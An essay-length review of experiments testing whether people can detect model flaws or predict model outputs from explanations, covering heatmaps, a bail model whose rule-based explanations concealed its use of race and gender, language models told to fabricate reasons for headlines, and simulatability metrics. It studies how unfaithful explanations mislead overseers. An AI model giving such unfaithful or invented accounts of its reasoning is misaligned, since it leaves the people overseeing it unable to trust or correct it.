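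The results in the table are slightly more favorable to explanations than that conclusion suggests. People who saw heatmaps or concept scores but got no warning rated the flawed model a point below the sound one. I would be surprised if that were enough to keep a hospital from using a bad model. A one-point gap also may not mean much, since people who got the warning but no explanation rated the flawed model a point above the sound one.

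The heatmaps also caused false alarms. When an X-ray had a tag on it, they tended to highlight the tag even if the model didn't use it. An engineer who trusted these heatmaps could try to fix a model that had nothing wrong with it.

Later in 2022, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* offered a different way to compare explanation methods on this problem and argued that some of them may reveal unknown flaws after all. If so, the explanations contain the information needed to find these flaws, but people would still have to notice it.

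### Hiding race from law students

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested what happens when someone tries to conceal a model's flaws, which nobody was doing with the previous models. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court.

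The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the other two. It consisted of if-then rules, so people could read it, but most participants saw only an explanation of it. The three explanations were also made of rules, and each agreed with the model on 97% to 99% of cases. In the main experiment, 41 students each saw either the model or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

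Of the students who saw the model itself, 9.1% said they trusted it. Of those who saw an explanation that included race, gender and the two facts they wanted, 10% trusted the model. The figure was 70% when the explanation left out all four, and 88% when it left out race and gender but included the two facts students wanted. Each percentage is based on only about ten people, but the gap between 10% and 70% is unlikely to be due to chance. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

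An explanation can agree with a model this closely and still be wrong about it, because facts about people are correlated. In the simplest case, *x*₁ and *x*₂ always have the same value. The model gives a positive answer when *x*₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation gives one when *x*₁ ≥ 0. Lakkaraju and Bastani define fidelity (which here does not mean faithfulness) as 1 minus the expected disagreement between the explanation and the model. The explanation therefore has perfect fidelity, even though it names a fact that the model never uses. This case is a counterexample to an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found in some tests of faithfulness, that two models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way.

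The students' answers made sense given what they had read, but they had no way to probe further. When six other students could explore the model with software that let them check things such as how it treated defendants of different races, only one trusted it. That is encouraging, but six is a very small number, and race is the first thing most people would think to check in a bail model. Like the concept scores, this approach works best for flaws that people already have in mind.

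### Wrong about the bird

An explanation can also be wrong about the world, regardless of what it implies about the model. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023), 136 people identified birds in 12 photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and explanation. Each participant saw three photographs for each combination of right or wrong answer and right or wrong explanation. The explanation was either a sentence about the bird's features or three similar photographs. In one case the AI correctly identified a Nashville warbler, but the three photographs showed a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart.

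Morrison and colleagues counted an explanation as right if it fitted the species that the AI had named, which is different from being faithful to the model. Software had picked the photographs by comparing numerical features of the images, so three birds of the wrong species might accurately reflect which images the software treated as similar. The experiment can therefore show how people cope with bad supporting evidence, but not how they cope with an unfaithful account of the model.

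Baer and colleagues report that people were less accurate when given wrong explanations, particularly non-experts. In a later experiment on architectural styles, people who had received wrong explanations also did worse afterwards, when they did the task without the AI. Spitzer, Holstein and Morrison (2025) call this a misinformation effect. A wrong explanation can therefore do harm even when the advice that comes with it is right, because people may remember the reason and apply it to the next case.

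### Made-up reasons for a headline

Researchers can get a false explanation from a language model by asking for one. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine that they were reporters using AI assistants to choose a headline. The participants saw suggestions in 11 styles. Some styles had no explanation, some had an ordinary one, and two had reasons that the researchers had told the model to make up.

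People first rated the responses one at a time. Their trust in the assistant averaged close to 4 out of 5, and the style made no significant difference (*p* = .60). When they then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness, they put the made-up reasons below the ordinary ones. Differences also appeared in Binns and colleagues' experiment once people could compare the four lenders. Most people who use a language model see one response at a time, so the ratings are probably closer to normal use than the rankings.

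The *p*-value of .60 for the ratings doesn't show that they were equal. Sharma and colleagues would have needed something like Baer and colleagues' second test to show that. In the ranking task, people had no way of knowing why the model suggested a headline, so they must have judged the reasons by how they sounded, and they might have ranked a more polished lie first. The ranking result therefore doesn't show that people can spot a lie when they have something to compare it with. Sharma and colleagues also had to assume that the ordinary explanations were faithful, which they acknowledge as a key limitation.

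Participants in that experiment reported their trust, with no penalty if it was misplaced. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) paid people for correctly judging whether a model's answers were right. They found that explanations arguing for an answer led people to accept more answers, whether or not the answers were right.

### Which sentence mattered?

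With reasoning traces, researchers can edit the trace and let the model continue from there, so they don't have to plant anything. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) used this method to test whether readers can tell which earlier sentence a later one depended on. The traces came from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, working on school maths problems.

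Suppose *M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁) is the next sentence that model *M* writes after the question *q* and the sentences so far. Levy and colleagues deleted one earlier sentence, *s*꜀, kept all the others, and had the model write the next sentence again. The target sentence depends on *s*꜀ if

*M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁) ≉ *M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁ without *s*꜀)

where ≉ means that the two results differ in meaning. They turned off the randomness in the models' output, so that only the deletion could cause a change. Another language model rated how similar the two versions were from 0 to 10, and the researchers kept only the clear cases, with scores of 2 or less or 8 or more.

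Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which mattered. As a hint, people also saw how the target would have begun without the crucial sentence. The 80 participants all had degrees and spent about 52 seconds on each of 50 questions. They got 29.0% right, where guessing would give 25%, and the best participant got 48%. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was correct on only 10 of them. People did better on DeepSeek-R1's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen3-32B's (20.9%, below chance).

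One of the questions helps to explain these scores. In the maths problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is the filler sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because the model started on a different sentence without it. The earlier sentence that repeats the 60 metres is an obvious choice, but the model could do without it because the distance was still in the problem.

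So the task partly tests whether people can predict which deletions would make a model write its sentences in another order. Someone who chose the sentence with the 60 metres may still have understood the arithmetic. The method also misses some dependencies, because if two sentences contain the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing. Readers usually want to know what the final answer depended on, but the researchers looked only at the next sentence, so the scores give little evidence of whether readers can tell.

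Still, people read the traces as if a person had written them, and that was a poor guide to what the models would do. Jacovi and Goldberg (2021) had described this kind of problem four years earlier in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" because an explanation can describe causes accurately while its readers take it as evidence of human-like behaviour. If they are right, making explanations more faithful won't be enough unless people also know how to read them.

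### Planted flaws and real ones

In most of these experiments, the researchers know the truth because they made something artificial, which may be easier or harder to judge correctly than the real thing. Baer and colleagues' heatmaps were wrong in only one way, by sitting too far to one side. Real heatmaps may have scattered errors or consistently highlight the wrong thing. The rule was also simpler than most real models would follow, since it concerned a single part of the curve.

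Planted flaws tend to be large. Adebayo and colleagues only counted a model as flawed if the false signal changed its answer more than 85% of the time. By comparison, the religious bias that Arcuschin and colleagues found in loan decisions shifted approvals by 3.7 percentage points. If people often miss large flaws when they see them explained, they will probably do worse with small ones, although no experiment here tested that directly. When a model is told to make up a false explanation, it may produce one odd enough for people to rank last, while the unfaithful explanations that models give unprompted can sound normal.

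Future experiments could use explanations that are unfaithful without researchers having made them so. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared the concepts that most affected three language models' answers with the concepts that appeared in the models' explanations. Researchers could use a similar measure to sort real explanations by faithfulness, then run an experiment like Baer and colleagues'. They would be less certain of the true explanation, because they would have to estimate it, but the flaws would be ones that people are likely to encounter.

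## Tests of whether people can predict a model's output

Researchers can show people explanations of a model, ask them to predict its output for some input, and compare their predictions with the actual output. The researchers need to be able to run the model, but they don't need to plant a flaw or know the true reasons for its answers. A model is simulatable to the extent that people can predict its outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that DARPA, the US military's research agency, used a similar definition in its explainable-AI programme.

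### Two kinds of prediction

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) developed test procedures that later researchers have used. One of their models was a neural network that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative with about 81% accuracy.

Their forward simulation test had four stages:

1. The participant studies 16 sentences, each with its true label and the model's verdict.
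2. She predicts the model's verdicts on 16 or 32 new sentences, without looking back at the ones she studied.
3. She studies the original 16 sentences again, this time with explanations of the verdicts.
4. She predicts the verdicts on the same new sentences again. These still have no explanations.

In the counterfactual simulation test, a participant sees a sentence, its true label, the model's output and an altered version of the sentence, then predicts the model's output for the altered version. The participant then repeats the same items with explanations of the original outputs. Software altered the sentences by swapping a few words for related ones. For example, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" became "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two."

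The model had classified the original as positive. LIME's explanation gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a negative weight to "sucks". The altered version kept both positive words, and "bothers" is a fair substitute for "sucks", so a careful reader could work out that the prediction would probably stay positive, which it did. Of the six responses from people who had LIME or prototype explanations, three were correct before they saw the explanations and five were correct afterwards.

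In both tests, the measure is

change = accuracy after explanations − accuracy before explanations

A prediction counts as right if it matches the model's verdict, even when the model is wrong about the film. Someone who predicts 20 of 32 verdicts correctly at first (62.5%) and 24 after seeing explanations (75%) has improved by 12.5 percentage points. Researchers still score people this way. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested explanations of a bird classifier, points out that a participant can name the bird correctly and still fail to predict the model's mistake.

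### Four ways to get a misleading score

A forward test is trivial if people can read the answer off the explanation. LIME's display includes the model's predicted probability, so a participant who sees the display can copy the answer from it. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same items for explaining and for testing. They kept the two separate by explaining only the study sentences in the forward test and only the unaltered sentences in the counterfactual test.

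A score also needs a baseline, because people who predict 70% of verdicts correctly after seeing explanations might have done as well without them. Hase and Bansal therefore had participants make predictions both before and after seeing explanations. Before seeing any, participants averaged 63% on film reviews and 71% on a second dataset.

People can also succeed by ignoring the model. Someone who judges each review for herself would match an 81% accurate model about 81% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of correct and incorrect verdicts of each kind, which reduces the expected score for this strategy to 50%. They also made sure that half the alterations in the counterfactual test changed the verdict. The balanced test contains far more of the model's mistakes than people would meet in normal use, so the scores can't be read as everyday accuracy. *Do LLM Self-Explanations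 Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) relied partly on instructions, telling participants to predict the robot's answer and not to give their own.

A test that lets people skip items favours explanations that apply to very few cases. Suppose a rule covers one review in ten and always predicts the model's output correctly for those. People could answer only those items and score 100% without knowing what the model does with the other 90%. Hase and Bansal required an answer to every item.

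Their own design has a weakness, which Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Everyone predicted first without explanations and then with them, so practice could have raised the second score. Practice probably had little effect. On film reviews, the average change across five kinds of explanation was only 1.7 points, so practice could have helped much only if the explanations themselves lowered scores.

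### Adjusting for leaks

Researchers sometimes test whether a written explanation helps people predict the answer it explains. Keeping study and test items apart doesn't help in this case, because such explanations often leak the answer. For example, "The reviewer clearly loved it" reveals that the verdict is positive, although it may be a sensible explanation.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a measure for this situation. An observer predicts the model's output three times: from the input *x* alone, from the explanation *e* alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough to get the output right, the item counts as leaking. The researchers then calculate the benefit of the explanation separately for leaking and non-leaking items and take the plain average of the two:

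LAS = ½ [(Acc(*x*, *e*) − Acc(*x*)) for non-leaking items + (Acc(*x*, *e*) − Acc(*x*)) for leaking items]

Here is an invented example with 100 reviews.

| | Reviews | Right from review alone | Right from review and explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 56 | 76 | +25 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 14 | 12 | −10 points |

Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 88%, an apparent gain of 18 points. The adjusted score is (25 − 10) / 2, or 7.5, because the explanations that didn't give the answer away misled the observer and lowered accuracy by 10 points.

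Hase and colleagues found a more extreme case when models had to say how two sentences were logically related. With one type of model, the observer predicted 93.7% of the outputs correctly from the input and explanation, but the adjusted score was −15.8. (The observer was usually a language model, whose item-by-item scores correlated only moderately with those of the researchers when they did the task themselves.)

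The adjustment limits the reward for leaking but doesn't remove it, because averaging only keeps leaking items from counting for more than half the total. In one item, a model had to say what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. It answered "exhaustion", and the explanation was that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. The explanation does little more than repeat the answer, but the item earned the highest possible score because the observer's prediction went from wrong to right.

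Hase and colleagues don't consider it a fault in itself when an explanation leaks the answer, and explanations written by people did so on 85% of items in one dataset and 97% in another. But when online workers rated explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone gave away the answer. Ratings and a prediction test that doesn't account for leaking could therefore agree on which explanations are best simply because explanations that leak score higher on both.

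### What helped the students

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They excluded three, and ten of the rest took a second test with different data and explanations, giving 39 tests and 2,166 responses. Besides the film reviews, the students worked with tables of personal records, from which a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

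The study used five kinds of explanation. LIME listed five influential features with their weights. Anchor gave a rule that nearly guaranteed the model's output whenever it applied. The prototype method showed a similar, typical case. The decision boundary method changed the input step by step until the output flipped. The composite method combined all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

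| Explanation | Film reviews | Tabular data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

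Only two effects were significant, those of LIME on tabular data (*p* = .014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (*p* = .032). If no explanation had any effect, about one of the 20 estimates would still be significant by chance, so either result could be a false positive. The LIME result also comes from only 179 responses by a handful of students.

The other 18 results don't show that the explanations were useless. Anchor's effect on film reviews, for example, could plausibly have been anything from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 11. Hase and Bansal advise caution because the intervals are so wide.

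One of the harder items suggests why the explanations may have fallen short. The model liked "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" but turned negative when software changed it to "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events." Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" guaranteed a positive verdict, which says nothing about a sentence without that word. LIME gave all five of its words tiny weights, so nobody would have guessed from them that the changes mattered. Only 7 of 13 responses were right. (No real critic would write the altered sentence, but the model still has to do something with it.)

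The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the composite got the highest ratings on both kinds of data, but the composite did not clearly improve the accuracy of the students' predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. For tabular data, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. The ratings thus did not predict which explanations helped, although a modest relationship could have gone undetected.

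These were small models built for one task, and the figures are now mainly of historical interest. The procedures have aged better.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger test, with heatmaps on images. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed results from the 723 who passed the checks. Each participant saw only one kind of heatmap, or none, which avoids the problem of practice. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers and then predicted its answers on seven new images without heatmaps. They could look back at the study images. Hase and Bansal's students could not, and some of them had found it hard to remember what they had learned.

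In the first of three tasks, a model told huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that most people can't tell apart. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the model often confused. In the first and third tasks, half the images were ones the model got wrong, so recognising the animal didn't help people predict the model's output.

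These are the last-round accuracies for some of the groups. The unrelated heatmaps marked parts of the image that stand out visually and did not depend on the model.

| Group | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Unrelated heatmap | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Saliency | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

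Colin and colleagues score each method by dividing people's accuracy with heatmaps by their accuracy without them. For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM scores 84.1 / 62.9, or 1.34. Over all three rounds, three of the six heatmap methods helped significantly with huskies and wolves and three with leaves, but only SmoothGrad helped with both. None helped with foxes. Saliency was among the least useful methods for huskies and wolves but among the most useful for leaves, so it isn't safe to choose a method for one task because it worked on another.

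The researchers conclude from the results with unrelated heatmaps that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The results for dogs and foxes fit that conclusion, but people shown unrelated heatmaps did slightly better on leaves than people shown no heatmap.

Colin and colleagues also tested the heatmaps' faithfulness with an erasure test. Heatmaps that did well on this test were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less useful. The study compared only six methods, too few to rule out a weak relationship. Still, developers often use this test to choose between methods, and here it would have been a poor guide to which ones help people.

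Colin and colleagues explain the fox result by noting that heatmaps show people only where to look. If the model's output depends on the ears, highlighting them doesn't show whether pointed or rounded ears lead to a given answer. People had the same problem with Baer and colleagues' heatmaps, even though those were perfectly accurate. As evidence for their explanation, Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. But they compared only three tasks, which differed in many other ways, so it's hard to be sure that similarity was the cause.

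### The flat with three bathrooms

A person who can predict a model may still not know when to believe it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people. The model estimated the prices of flats in New York, and its simpler version was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

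A more complex version used eight features. In the first experiment, 1,250 people were split into groups that saw the two-feature or the eight-feature model, with its formula either visible or hidden, or had no model at all. After ten practice flats, people with a model predicted what it would say about each new flat, saw its answer, and then estimated the price themselves. These are the averages for ten ordinary flats:

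| Model | Error in predicting the model | Gap between own estimate and the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 |

People who saw the short formula were by far the best at predicting the model's output, while people who saw the long formula seem to have predicted it worse than those shown no formula. But people who saw the short formula followed the model's advice no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. All the groups given a model came closer to the true prices than the group without one, though they would have come closer still by copying the model's predictions.

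The test ended with two unusual flats, one of them invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The short formula values it at $1,516,000, mostly because of the bathrooms. People who could see a formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't (*p* = .003). The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average.

The group that best predicted the model's output was not the best at catching its mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd flat, or that people had stuck too closely to the figure they had just predicted. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before seeing the model, and a visible formula no longer made them worse at correcting it. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, had no prediction task. People who saw the formula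 again corrected the price less, but the difference was not significant when a message warned them that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

The problem returned when nobody had to predict the model's output, so people sticking to their own predictions can't be the whole cause. The researchers favour information overload, which fits the results, but two numbers and a subtraction are not much information. The formula may instead have made the high price look justified until the warning gave people a reason to doubt it. Either way, asking people for their own estimate first and flagging unusual cases both look like easy precautions.

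### Is prediction understanding?

Baer and colleagues call prediction a minimal requirement. If people predict a model's output well above chance when prior knowledge can't help them, they must have learned something about how the model works. But their understanding may be incomplete or wrong, as it was for the people who predicted those simulated decisions well but named the wrong rule.

Some correct predictions may come from people following the explanation as a set of instructions. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people weights, decision trees or both to explain models that judged wine and mushrooms, and used the results to check a computer simulation of how people reason. In their interviews with 24 students, one strategy was to multiply each value by its weight and roughly add the results. A student who does this may be unable to predict the output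 once the explanation is removed. With decision trees, people predicted significantly worse when they had to remember the tree than when they could read it.

People also did worse on the counterfactual task, which in this experiment meant changing one feature to get a different output. This requires working backwards from the result. Someone can know that more alcohol improves a wine's score without knowing how much more is needed to change the model's output. Similarly, a loan applicant who can predict the model's decisions may not be able to work out how to get her loan approved.

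Even perfect predictions show only that someone can predict the model on the cases tested. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose ten ordinary flats on which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same answer, to the nearest $100,000. Someone who had learned the wrong formula could have predicted the model on those flats as well as someone who had learned the right one. But the two models differed by about $90,000 on a flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

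People who couldn't see the formula predicted prices that were too low for a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, apparently because they assumed that the model would, like them, treat three bathrooms as too many. The ordinary flats would not have corrected that assumption. To expose it, a test needs cases where sensible but mistaken ideas about the model lead to wrong predictions. The researchers could design such flats because they knew from the formula how much each bathroom added to the predicted price. With a model they couldn't read, they would have had to search for inputs it handled badly.

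## Tests of whether people can predict a language model from its own explanations

A language model can explain any of its answers, but the explanation usually includes the answer. When researchers asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca, it answered yes. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, that a BLT contains bacon, and that one might therefore be hard to find.

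Hase and colleagues' adjustment limits the credit an explanation gets for leaking its answer like this. The alternative is to ask people to predict the model's answer to a related question, which the explanation doesn't state. This is also closer to what people want from an explanation, since few would read one for every output just to learn what the model has already done.

### Pork belly in Casablanca

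The Casablanca question comes from Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, whose procedure later researchers have built on. They used yes-or-no questions that require several facts, from a collection called StrategyQA. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the questions and explained themselves, either by reasoning before the answer or by justifying it afterwards. The test then had three steps:

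1. Language models read each explanation and write ten follow-up questions whose answers it seems to imply.
2. People read the original question, the answer and the explanation, and judge whether these entail an answer to each follow-up. If they don't, the follow-up drops out.
3. The researchers put the remaining follow-ups to the model and compare its answers with the ones people inferred.

One follow-up question was whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca. A reader of the BLT explanation would expect another yes, but GPT-4 answered no. The explanation was factually correct but gave readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer.

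Chen and colleagues score explanations in two ways. Let *n* be the number of follow-ups that remain, *h*(*x*′) the answer that a person infers for follow-up *x*′, and *o*(*x*′) the model's actual answer. Precision is the share of inferences that were right:

precision = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*h*(*x*′) = *o*(*x*′)]

The bracket counts as 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Generality is the variety of the follow-ups that the explanation covers:

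generality = 1 − (1 / *n*(*n* − 1)) Σ α(*x*′, *x*″)

Here α is the similarity between two different follow-up questions, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. One version of α is the intersection over union of the words in the two questions, ignoring small words such as "is" and "to".

Suppose there are three follow-up questions. The first is "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" The second has "difficult" instead of "hard" and "a pepperoni pizza" instead of "pork belly". The third asks whether cafés are easy to find there. The explanation implies nothing about cafés, so the third question is excluded. If GPT-4 answers no about the pork belly and yes about the pizza, precision is 1/2. The two remaining questions share two words ("find" and "Casablanca") out of eight, so their similarity is 0.25 and generality is 0.75.

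Part of that 0.75 comes from differences in wording rather than meaning, because "hard" and "difficult" count as different words. Generality also doesn't reflect how many follow-ups were excluded, so an explanation that covered only two of its ten follow-ups could still score well if those two were very different.

### What 80% precision means

The annotators were online workers who had passed an exam by getting at least 9 of 11 questions right. They earned about $18 an hour and could message the researchers with questions. Three people judged each follow-up, and they often disagreed about what an explanation implied, with only moderate agreement overall (a kappa of about .50).

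In a second task, the models chose the more helpful of two replies to an online post. Agreement between people was only .27, and agreement between GPT-4 and people was slightly higher, at .30. Chen and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 instead of people as the predictor, so the precision they report for this task (85% to 93%) is based only on GPT-4's predictions.

To check the procedure, they took StrategyQA questions that the models had answered correctly and forced the models to justify the opposite answer. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The test can detect an explanation that argues for the wrong answer, but real explanations usually differ in subtler ways.

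On StrategyQA, precision for GPT-3.5 was about 77% whether the explanation came before or after the answer. For GPT-4, it was 81% when the explanation came before the answer and 84% when it came after. These results do not show that reasoning written before the answer is a better guide to the model, even though it can influence the answer.

Chen and colleagues call this precision low, and guessing would give 50%. People aren't perfectly predictable from their own explanations either. When the annotators explained their own answers and then answered follow-ups, precision was 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4 on the same questions. So part of the shortfall from 100% probably comes from the method. The annotators may have remembered their explanations and tried to be consistent, which would make 91.5% too high a benchmark.

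A bigger problem is that nobody made predictions without an explanation. The models got about 76% of the original questions right, so someone who knew the correct answers to the follow-ups might have predicted many of the models' answers anyway. The 80% also covers only the follow-ups that people thought they could infer, which were 58.7% of all follow-ups. Multiplying the two figures suggests that the explanations led people to a correct prediction on a little under half of them all.

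Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. Among the four explanations of each question, which came from two models and two methods, plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (.012, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Noise in the plausibility ratings can't easily explain this, because different people's ratings correlated at .388. Noise in the precision scores might explain some of it, since each score rested on only about six usable follow-ups. A weak relationship could have gone undetected, but choosing the most plausible of the four explanations would not have reliably selected the most precise. The researchers warn that training models to write explanations people approve of may therefore not make the models easier to predict.

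### Taking the explanation at its word

Chen and colleagues asked annotators what an explanation entails because annotators disagreed about what they could predict from one. In one example, a model explains that a monkey would not outlive a human, since monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought they could predict how the model would answer if asked whether turtles can outlive sharks, because it evidently compares lifespans. Others thought they couldn't, because it had given no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

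The researchers' rules settle some of these cases. Readers must accept what the model wrote, even if it is false, and use their own general knowledge only to fill gaps. If a model writes that omnivores can use chopsticks, the reader should predict that it will answer yes when asked whether pigs can use them.

These rules make the task less subjective, but people don't normally read this way. One worked example for model judges uses an explanation that gives an elephant's weight as about one pound. Under the rules, the reader should predict that the model will answer that an elephant can't defeat a tiger. Most people would assume the weight was a mistake and expect the model to get the tiger question right. Ordinary readers also don't stop to ask whether an explanation strictly covers the next question, so they may generalise from it anyway, including to the 41% of follow-ups where Chen and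 colleagues' annotators declined to predict.

Precision is therefore best read as measuring how often an explanation would mislead a careful reader who took it literally. So it partly tests whether the model is consistent, and even that test depends on the model giving stable answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a single answer about pork belly is weak evidence of what GPT-4 usually does.

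### More confident, barely more accurate

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, which Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth of the University of Vienna published in January 2026, compares predictions made with and without explanations, a comparison that Chen and colleagues left out. The 28 volunteers were students, most of whom used language models often. They saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They had to choose yes or no even if they had no idea. In a second phase, they did the same but also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

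Hong and Roth changed each of 50 questions in seven ways to produce follow-up questions. Language models wrote three of the follow-ups freely, and the other four came from specific changes to the wording, such as replacing "car" with "sports car". The table gives the share of correct predictions, with 100 predictions per row in each phase.

| Follow-up question | Example | Without explanation | With explanation |
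|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | | 58% | 58% |
| Changed assumption | If Dustin Hoffman's Oscars were the size, shape and weight of bowling pins, could they replace the pins? | 36% | 40% |
| Added context | Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet? | 76% | 82% |
| Changed word | Could a cheetah outrun a sports car? | 76% | 80% |
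| Changed quantity | Do some birds fly? (instead of "all birds") | 82% | 84% |
| All | | 61.4% | 63.4% |

With explanations, people's average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 (just above "moderately confident") to 4.38 (well above "confident"). Their accuracy rose by two points, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, and they were still wrong more than a third of the time.

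Hong and Roth nonetheless conclude in the abstract that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for people as well as for model judges. This is hard to reconcile with their table, where people did slightly worse on one kind of follow-up and no better on another. They report no significance test. If the two phases had been separate samples of 700, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, which is larger than the gain. A test that paired the two predictions for each question might be more sensitive. But the explanations always came second, so practice and a second look at the questions could also have helped people. The results are compatible with either a small benefit from explanations or no benefit.

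The rise in confidence is far too large to dismiss in the same way, although the instructions may have contributed to it. One line in them described the explanation as covering the robot's reasoning about the follow-up question, when it covered the original question. A volunteer who believed this would have had good reason to feel confident.

The volunteers' written reasons show how explanations can help or mislead. Explanations helped when the follow-up question depended on something they had mentioned. One volunteer used a remark about programmes that provide free or cheap school lunches to predict an answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer took this to mean that the model would judge police officers to be in danger, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

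Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 points on average and the stronger model's by about 15. But the models could decline to guess, and the researchers counted this as a wrong answer. When GPT-4 had written both the reasoning and the follow-ups, the stronger model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% overall, but only from 86% to 88% on the questions it chose to answer. Most of the gain came from answering more often. The volunteers couldn't decline, so their two-point gain is more comparable to the model's gain on the questions it answered than to its overall gain.

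The model judges matched the volunteers' predictions about 60% of the time in both phases. If chance agreement was 50%, kappa was only about .2. A June follow-up, Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), used only model judges and calls it an open question how closely such judges match human thinking. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that model judges can bypass the explanations altogether.

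### How the test questions change the verdict

People's accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% to 82% depending on how Hong and Roth changed the question. These differences are much larger than any effect of the explanations. People predicted GPT-4 well when the quantities changed but did worse than a coin toss when the assumptions changed, so a researcher who used only one of these changes would reach a conclusion that depended on which one they chose.

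The choice also affects how useful an explanation appears. With the same GPT-4 reasoning, the stronger model judge gained 1 point on questions with added context and 23 on questions with changed quantities. It already got 82% of the added-context questions right without an explanation, which left little to gain. (Much of the 23 points again came from declining less often.)

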